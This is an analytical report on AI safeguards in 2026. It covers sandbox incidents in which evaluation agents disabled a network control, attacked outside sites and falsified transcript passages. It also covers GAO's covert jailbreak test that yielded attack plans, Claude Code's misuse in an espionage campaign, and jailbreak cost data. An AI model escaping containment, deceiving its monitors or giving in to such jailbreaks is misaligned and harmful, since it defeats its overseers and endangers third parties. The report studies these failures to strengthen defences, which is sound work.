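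In the last tests, the agents had no network, only a mock control that appeared to block a connection. They disabled it in all three complete runs. Because the control was a dummy, this result shows that the agents would try to remove a barrier, but not that they could leave a well-built closed sandbox. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

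Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model released that month, but Epoch AI has not independently verified which models were involved. Reports differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80, which may be the total used rather than the number active on the first day. The article also says that Google knows about the tests, but that nobody outside the company knows whether it has improved its protections.

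### What the developers changed and how far they tested it

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and, five days later, halted all training and use of the internal model and others derived from it. It then began to rebuild its research systems. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that no single failure opens a way out. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff understood where an alert came from and let the run continue.

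OpenAI reports that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a useful minimum check, but it tests the monitor only against the one attack OpenAI already knew about. A future model might leave fewer signs in its reasoning or falsify its records. The agents in July had already researched how to do this, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI answers that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

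In its August report, OpenAI says it will regularly have its own models attack the rebuilt sandboxes, which would be the right kind of test. The first assessments were under way, but the report gives no results. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned repairs, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their findings, though they say they noted any important redactions. METR has since called for independent investigations that would examine, among other things, whether a developer's planned measures address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

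Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused some training as well (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms, and was arranging a review by METR. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It also plans to check that each task can be solved in the intended way. This takes little effort and might have prevented much of the trouble in July, since the incidents at both OpenAI and AISI involved impossible tasks. But AISI does not want to depend on this check, and writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

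### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stress that ordinary users do not get models in this condition. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the instructions and software used in its products cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tried. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did, but its post includes no test result for this.

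These arguments can reasonably reassure customers. They offer less reassurance to people whose systems an agent might attack from inside a laboratory, because developers will keep measuring their most capable models without those safeguards. A hundredfold reduction is also less comforting when applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, since it would leave seven. Seven might have achieved nothing, because the attack relied on many agents sharing what they found, but OpenAI has not reported a trial that would settle the question.

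The October tests partly check the claim about ordinary use, because Trajectory Labs left on the protections built into Google's service. Agents still attacked Epoch AI's website. They had been given an impossible task and told never to stop. Few customers would give such instructions on purpose, though one could easily set an impossible task by mistake.

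## The US government's covert test of four chatbots, 2026

Nobody intended harm in the sandbox incidents, but a US government test the same year dealt with a user who intends it. The investigators used chatbots that anyone could subscribe to, with the developers' safeguards in place.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It covertly tested four chatbots after Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked it to examine malicious uses of AI. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, presents the results. GAO's earlier *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024) reported that developers recognised their models might remain open to attack after release, despite continuous monitoring.

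### How the investigators worked

The threat was a person who wants to carry out a physical attack and uses an ordinary chatbot as an adviser. After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. It then picked the four most used chatbots as of April 2026, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. In its report, GAO labels the chatbots A to D and does not disclose which is which or the prompts it used.

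The investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026, and the companies did not know about the test. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. When a chatbot refused, the investigators tried common techniques for getting past safeguards. They then checked the information they had obtained by doing their own research, visiting the places named and interviewing experts.

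All four chatbots resisted somewhat but eventually supplied information that GAO considered usable in an attack. Each took less than 12 hours, although GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive devices would work, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some maps were inaccurate, some answers overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match the event planned for it. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, told Cybernews that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". That cannot be true of everything they produced,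 because GAO's results show that only those two proposed exact dates, so one of them must have made the date error. He may have meant only the technical instructions.

The investigators did not test every instruction, and they changed some checks for safety reasons. GAO says it assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and that an actual attack would also depend on circumstances outside the chatbots' control.

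### Safeguards that acted afterwards

If a chatbot fails to refuse a request, the company can still notice the suspicious conversation and act against the user. One company suspended an investigator's account, only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* indicates that their chatbots were the two in the grid scenario, and that the investigators had received the information before it was removed. GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

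None of this stopped the investigators from getting what they wanted. A late suspension could still prevent an attack, because someone with a plan needs time to obtain materials and travel. The suspension would help most if the company also warned the police. Closing the account achieves much less if the user can open another one or switch to a different company's chatbot. GAO's test ended with the plan, so it could not measure how often detection would have come in time.

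Homeland Security News Wire describes refusal as a first lock and argues that most of the defences behind it are unfinished. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic wrote that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That is a sensible way to design a system, but it makes the later defences more important, and the test provides little evidence that they worked.

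### Hours instead of weeks

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no comparison group. The test therefore could not show how much further the investigators got with the chatbots than they would have with an ordinary internet search. Laboratory trials with control groups are designed to measure this difference, which is called uplift.

GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its work. Yet in the summary on its website, GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" and claimed that the chatbots combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the time taken with the chatbots, but its published summary gives no source for the "weeks or months", and no second team tried the same task without a chatbot.

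The claim is plausible, since chatbots are good at collecting scattered information. But the investigators were not complete beginners. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they made the plans by combining the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO replied that its description of its methods gave further detail, and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

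A comparison group would have dealt with both complaints. Investigators of similar experience could have planned the same attack with only a search engine, and the same experts could have marked both sets of plans without knowing which was which. The difference in marks would then have measured the chatbot's contribution.

### How much four successes prove

GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and gave no basis for ranking the chatbots. Each chatbot faced only one of the two scenarios, so how it would have done on the other is unknown.

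The small number of trials matters less than it would have if the chatbots had passed, because one successful attempt disproves a claim that a chatbot cannot be made to help, while even hundreds of harmless answers could miss a rare failure. One success is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. If the only attempt on a chatbot succeeds, that rules out only true success rates below 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

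Treating the four tests as repetitions of a single experiment gives a stronger result. If the chance of success in each test is *p*, the chance of four successes is *p*⁴, which falls below 5 percent when *p* is less than about 0.47. On that reading, people like GAO's investigators would succeed at least about half the time. The calculation assumes that the tests were independent and equally difficult, and neither is likely. The scenarios differed, and investigators who had got past one chatbot's safeguards could try the same approach on the next.

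### Three bad answers in 325

One company's own count makes its safeguards look better. FedScoop reports on a GAO video interview in which Walsh said the agency had discussed more than 300 prompts with the company, which he did not name. The company's representatives said about a third of the prompts had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something safer. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but he added that the investigators had still obtained the information they were after.

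OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and, according to FedScoop, identified three that fell short of its policies, or less than 1 percent. This is compatible with GAO's result because a user who can keep asking does not need a high success rate. If each request had a 1 percent chance of getting a forbidden answer, 325 independent requests would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one. An investigator who learns from each refusal should do better than that.

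Another difference is that OpenAI judged single responses against its rules, while GAO judged what the investigators had obtained by the end. A response can comply with the rules and still supply part of a plan. Companies that score only single responses would therefore miss some of the help a chatbot gives over a conversation, as OpenAI had already found with users in distress.

OpenAI then gave the 325 requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model refused the requests that had led to the three bad answers, and it generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify OpenAI's comparison.

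Even if the figures are right, replaying old requests tests the model only against a fixed list of attacks. The investigators wrote each request in response to what the older model had just told them, and would have tried something else if GPT-6 Astra had refused. With Gemini 2.5, attacks developed against its predecessor mostly failed, but attacks adapted to it often succeeded. OpenAI's replay shows that the new model handles these particular requests better. Showing that it is harder to misuse would require another covert test in which investigators are free to change their approach.

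### Newer models and paying customers

The other companies also said that their products had improved. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. It also cited its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities and said it expected users to comply, but a policy does not stop someone who is planning a crime. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology, including the model's ability to refuse when a user hides a harmful intention. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News the test took place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT.

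All of this may be true, but a company could give the same answer to almost any audit, because investigators can only test existing products and new models arrive every few months. The versions GAO tested had passed whatever tests their developers required and were on sale to the public, so the results are evidence about how well those tests worked.

SpaceXAI objected more specifically that it adjusts its moderation to the type of account, and that it considers the paid, US-based accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. The result may not hold for every Grok user. But someone planning an attack inside the United States could easily have a paid American account, so GAO's choice of accounts suited its scenarios.

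Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. According to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), the company also said it could not verify GAO's findings. It asked GAO for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards. GAO's good reason for keeping the prompts from the public does not apply to the companies, which need them to fix the weaknesses.

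### A closer stand-in for an attacker

GAO's test had several features that the developers' own tests lack. The investigators were undercover, so no company could treat their accounts differently or tighten a filter for the test. They also tested the finished products, including moderation and account monitoring, whereas developers often test a model separately from those protections. Finally, they started with a goal instead of a list of forbidden questions, so they had to decide what to ask, combine the answers and check whether the result made sense.

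In an earlier outside test with some of the same features, in March 2026, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots about violent attacks. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Unlike GAO's test, this one gives rates for individual responses, but GAO went further by checking with experts and on site whether the information would be useful.

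The investigators still differed from real attackers in ways that could make the test too hard or too easy for the chatbots. They were professionals who could ask a bomb squad commander whether an answer was right. A lone attacker usually cannot, and would have to act on the wrong maps and dates along with the correct instructions. But a real attacker could also spend weeks on a plan and choose a model with no safeguards. In April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre showed members of Congress how such models work, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

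A covert test also cannot show how many people try to use chatbots this way, or whether those who do become more dangerous. In March, the House Homeland Security Committee sent GAO a separate request on that subject, about how AI could change terrorism, from propaganda and recruitment to planning.

The test also provides little evidence about the classifiers that Anthropic built against biological and chemical weapons, because both of GAO's scenarios concerned conventional attacks, which those classifiers were not designed to block.

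### Hearings planned for 2027

GAO published the report after what Walsh called "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release it. Unlike most GAO reports, it contains no recommendations, because GAO normally addresses those to government agencies and private companies own the chatbots. Any response is therefore up to Congress and the companies.

Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. She has said one of its first hearings will cover AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She wants AI companies to strengthen safeguards before release, update them regularly and report illegal activity to the police, and she is considering a legal requirement for more rigorous testing.

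If Congress requires tests before release, they will have to differ from GAO's, because the developer would know the test was coming and the testers would have a model without the accounts, monitoring and other protections that surround it in use. Such tests could find weaknesses early enough to fix them. The government would also have to keep testing covertly to learn whether the finished product still helps someone planning an attack.

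## Recorded misuse of AI systems and the evidence that safeguards reduce it

GAO's investigators posed as attackers, but AI companies have records of real ones because they can examine what banned users asked their models to do. In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that somebody was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

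### What the attackers did with Claude

The operators picked the targets and connected Claude to widely available security tools. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

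Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the attackers' tactical work. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it reported.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed because the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for, and no single request revealed the whole attack. Monitoring eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and alerted the authorities and some of the affected organisations. But the bans could not undo the intrusions that had already succeeded, and there was evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams.

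Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect attacks earlier. It did not report how much sooner the new measures would have detected this campaign.

### Whether the tests had represented this attacker

Before the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic had fair warning that models were getting better at cyber tasks. Its announcement of the campaign cited evaluations in which their cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. These evaluations measure what a model can do when it cooperates. The campaign's success also depended on whether Claude and the monitoring systems would recognise an attack split into pieces by people who lied about their purpose. Anthropic's full account of the campaign mentions no test of this before release.

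State hackers are an obvious threat, so someone had probably thought of them. But a test that scores one request at a time would have passed Claude for helping with many of these requests, since each looked legitimate on its own. A more realistic test would have a covert team run a whole campaign against practice networks through ordinary accounts, and would measure how many hours passed before somebody stopped it and how far the team had got by then.

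### Doubts about the account

Security specialists complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Threat reports usually list technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, so that other organisations can look for the same attacker, but Anthropic's listed none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one specialist, who writes as djnn, objecting that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The missing traces are a better reason for doubt than his accusation, which concerns the company's motives and does not show that any of its facts are wrong.

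Researchers also questioned how autonomous Claude had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them.

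The figure of 80 to 90 percent does not show whether Claude ran the operation, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests. An ordinary scanning program also sends nearly all the requests in an attack, but it does not run the operation. A better measure would be how many of the important decisions Claude made without a person, and how many of those were right.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, have since matched GTG-1002's activity to 30 techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods. They also work for Anthropic, so this adds detail but not independent confirmation. Anthropic's later reports are easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), for example, gives technical traces for several operations and notes that Microsoft had separately described a method used by one of the groups, a Russian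 espionage operation.

### What the misuse reports count

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that, by October 2025, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began public reporting in February 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage to dating fraud. These reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that companies stop some of it, but they cannot show what share gets through, because nobody knows the total number of attempts. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Bengio and colleagues find that harms such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

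Changes in recorded misuse are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of that period to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers conclude that attackers are doing riskier things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

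Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise in the share of higher-risk accounts, from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second. That is a change from about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every lower-risk one to about 1.28. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at finding higher-risk accounts, and no better at finding the others, the share would rise by this much without any change in what attackers did. The rise could also mean that safeguards worked, by driving away less serious offenders and leaving the determined ones. The 832 accounts were also a selection, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to classify them.

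Some misuse comes to light only through outsiders. The investigation of a Cambodian scam network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Other attackers hide by using access keys stolen from paying customers. According to Anthropic, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. His tool switched between keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. Blocking a stolen key does not stop an attacker who can switch to another.

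The word "disrupted" also covers very different outcomes, and a count of bans gives them all the same weight. Before Anthropic stopped them, criminals had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and the Russian group had copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. By contrast, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts whose posts mostly attracted little or no attention, so closing the accounts probably prevented very little harm.

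Even when the harm is large, it is hard to tell how much of it the AI caused. Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but they have no matching operation without AI to compare it with. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) notes that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity seems to have mattered more than the use of AI. If so, removing the popular accounts would have reduced the operation's reach more than removing access to the chatbot.

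### When blocked users go elsewhere

A refusal can be counted as a success even when it doesn't prevent the misuse. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. According to OpenAI, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used AI models that the operators ran on their own computers.

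Researchers call it displacement when people blocked by one AI system get the same help from another. Suppose 1,000 people seek harmful help from one chatbot and would all get it if the chatbot had no safeguards. A new safeguard blocks 900 of them. If all 900 give up, successful misuse falls by 90 percent. But if 720 of the 900 get the same help from another chatbot, 820 people still succeed, and successful misuse falls by only 18 percent. The first chatbot's company would record a 90 percent fall in both cases.

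More generally, let *b* be the share of users the safeguard blocks and *d* the share of those who switch. Let *s* be the help they get elsewhere, as a fraction of what the first chatbot would have given. Harmful help then falls by *b*(1 − *ds*). With *b* at 90 percent, the results are:

| Blocked users who switch | Reduction if the other system helps as much | Reduction if it helps half as much |
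|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 54% |
| All | 0% | 45% |

If 80 percent of blocked users switched to an equally helpful system, improving the first chatbot's safeguard from 90 to 99 percent would reduce the number who succeed only from 820 to 802. Giving the second chatbot a safeguard that blocks 90 percent of the new arrivals would reduce the number from 820 to 172, as long as there was no third chatbot to try.

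*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, for the non-profit research group FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, so a test made up only of direct requests would have given it a perfect score. But three jailbreaks succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every subject. One was a public jailbreak for the model's previous version, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 minutes and two and a half hours.

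The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when Anthropic's researchers tested it with successful jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues' summary does not give the number of prompts, and they did not measure whether the answers would help someone carry out an attack. But the safeguards failed almost every time, so a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion about them. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but not to copies that people have already downloaded.

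Some commercial models can be jailbroken cheaply, so misuse does not require an open-weight model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four commercial models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding universal jailbreaks for every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An attacker who doesn't mind which model they use can choose the cheapest one to jailbreak. These amounts assume an attacker who makes little effort, and skilled people found many more jailbreaks for some of the models.

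The most capable models may have abilities that others lack, in which case an attacker who switches to another model loses those abilities. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about four months. If that gap also holds for a dangerous ability, which it may not, safeguards on the leading model delay people who cannot bypass them by about four months. After that, they can use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. That delay can be long enough to fix a set of software flaws, but it is very little time to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

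### Why blocking can still deter people

The 18 percent in the example depends on four fifths of blocked users finding an equally good replacement. Nobody has measured the real share, and attackers' behaviour suggests that other models are not always good enough. The Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to attack American AI policy, even though OpenAI does not allow access from China and Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose ChatGPT, but they evidently preferred it enough to disguise their location to use it.

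Criminals also go to considerable lengths to get Claude. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed, according to Anthropic. If a downloaded model had served equally well, the group would have had little reason to try. (Stolen access has other attractions, since it is free to the thief and makes the attack look like the owner's work.)

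Switching chatbots after a refusal takes time and gives another company a chance to notice the misuse, and some users will lose interest after a few attempts. A refusal may therefore reduce harm just by causing delay, as child-resistant caps do. The comparison best fits impulsive or half-hearted users, since a government agency with hundreds of staff is much less likely to give up.

Detecting misuse, unlike refusing a request, can let a company warn victims, as Anthropic could with some of the victims of GTG-1002. Someone running a model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, so if safeguards push users towards private copies, companies will report fewer cases of misuse even if the harm stays the same. In practice, many attackers combine services. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it increasingly found groups using several AI models, and that one influence operation,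 probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban.

### Comparisons before and after a safeguard

The natural way to find out whether a safeguard works is to compare the amount of harm before and after it is introduced, but such comparisons are rare. OpenAI made one and reported a fall in poor answers to users in distress, although it measured the chatbot's answers rather than what happened to the users.

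Anthropic's September report allows a rough comparison between models. All the misuse cases except one of illicit copying involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Claude Fable or Mythos, which have stronger protections against cyberattacks. Anthropic mentions those protections alongside this result, and they may well have contributed to it. But fewer people could use the most capable model for part of the period. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the company was still studying it before making it available to the wider public. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or have avoided detection on the newer ones. And if the safeguards led attackers to switch from Fable to Opus, the comparison would make the safeguards look effective even though the attacks continued on another Anthropic model.

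The effect of safeguards is easier to measure for sexualised images, because outsiders can count the ones that people post. In January 2026, Grok's operator restricted its image tools after users had made sexualised pictures of real people. Researchers could sample Grok's public posts from the weeks before and after the change and have people label the images without knowing the dates. They could then estimate the number of sexualised images in each period by multiplying their share of the sample by the total number of images.

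A fall in that count would still have several possible explanations. News coverage may have attracted a burst of users who would soon have lost interest anyway. The platform may have deleted more images before researchers could collect them. Users may have switched to private chats or another image generator. Counting images from a comparable tool over the same weeks would help test two of these explanations. If that tool's count rose as Grok's fell, some users had probably moved, and if both fell, interest had probably faded.

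### Results with and without safeguards

A company can test its safeguards before release by running the same test with them switched on and off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should publish both results. Suppose two models each give dangerous answers to 2 percent of harmful requests with safeguards on, but with safeguards off, one does so for 4 percent and the other for 80 percent. The models would look identical if only the first result were published, but a jailbreak that removed all protection would raise the second model's rate far more. The result without safeguards shows how much depends on them, and the difference between the two results shows how much they achieve against the attacks in the test.

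In July 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that most companies published results on either their models' dangerous capabilities or their safeguards, but not both. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported dangerous capabilities for Claude 3.5 but not how well its safeguards worked, while Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta had published little more than a statement that it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for R1.

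Bowen and colleagues tried the approach themselves, although they had no access to models without safeguards. To measure knowledge, they used chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would answer them, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75 percent of the harmless versions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but it answered only 45 percent of the harmless questions correctly, so it had less dangerous knowledge to protect. The compliance rates alone would have made o1 and Gemini look equally risky.

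These models are old, and some companies have since published more. For example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Code compared results with and without auto mode. But a company can report results with and without a safeguard for one danger and report no results for another.

### What a credible estimate would require

To estimate how much misuse a safeguard prevents, researchers need to know roughly how much misuse occurs. Companies could estimate this by comparing the cases that two sources find independently. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 100 malicious accounts in a month, and outside partners report 50, of which the company had already found 20. The monitoring therefore caught 40 percent of the accounts that the partners reported. If it catches the same share of all malicious accounts, there were 250 in total, and neither source found 120 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations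 in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both sources notice the same careless offenders, which is likely. Companies could check it by having testers run covert misuse campaigns, as GAO did, and counting how many they detect.

Researchers would also have to find out what blocked users do next. A single company cannot see this, but several could compare the technical traces of banned users and report how many reappeared on another service. This comparison would miss people who switched to running a model on their own computer. Investigators might find some of those cases in seized machines or court records.

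Measuring the effect on victims requires data from outside the AI companies, such as banks' fraud figures or hospitals' poisoning records. For instance, OpenAI's February report describes a scam network that appeared to be making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI had to rely mainly on the scammers' own messages and could not verify them. Outside figures would also include harm that people continued to cause with other tools.

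Finally, the estimate needs a comparison group. Companies often introduce new features gradually, so they could choose at random which regions get a new scam filter first. They could then compare reported losses between regions for a few weeks. Regions would work better than individual accounts, since a blocked scammer can open another account. Scammers also work across borders, so the comparison would have to account for where they operate as well as where their victims live.

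No company could responsibly run such an experiment with safeguards against biological weapons, and there are no attacks to count. Estimating how much harm those safeguards prevent therefore requires combining separate measurements of how much the model helps attackers, how often they get past the safeguards, and what they could use instead. Each measurement is uncertain, and a company that measures only how often attackers get past its safeguards cannot say how much harm it has prevented.

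## Safety cases and legal duties that link tests to risk

A red team can report that a jailbreak took 30 hours to find, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate that harm from red-team results. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. In their example, a hypothetical developer has a model that would give attackers real help without safeguards, and must show that safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse below a stated limit. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one of several possible methods.

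A developer with a weaker model can make a simpler argument, that the model could not help an attacker much even without safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. Developers can no longer use this argument once their capability evaluations cannot rule out uplift.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The threat in the example is a novice who works alone, has little relevant experience and has a budget of less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. The developer must also argue that the model adds no serious risk by any other route. The developer would need a separate safety case for a state group like the one that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025.

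Experts then write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of an attack, and a red team tries to get the guarded model to answer them. Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unguarded model's answer. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more capable than the attackers they represent. Testers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. They earn bonuses for success but hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned gets a time penalty instead. A second team works out how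 long the penalty should be by trying to get around the company's identity checks.

The next step turns these hours into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage done by a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers will spend before giving up, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

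The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. (In the paper's formula for the world without the assistant, *p* is the curve for an unguarded assistant, which seems to be a misprint.)

The red team's results change *p*. If an attack takes *r* requests and the attacker can use *Q* answers per day, the attack takes *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get past them for that many requests. An attacker therefore gets as far in *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with the guarded assistant as in *r*/*Q* days with the unguarded one. In this model, safeguards stop people only by making the work longer, so that some give up before they finish.

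### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people begin an attempt each year. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10 percent chance of success, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage. The work takes 24 months without the assistant and 6 months with an unguarded one. The red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards adds 6 months, so the work takes 12 months with the guarded assistant.

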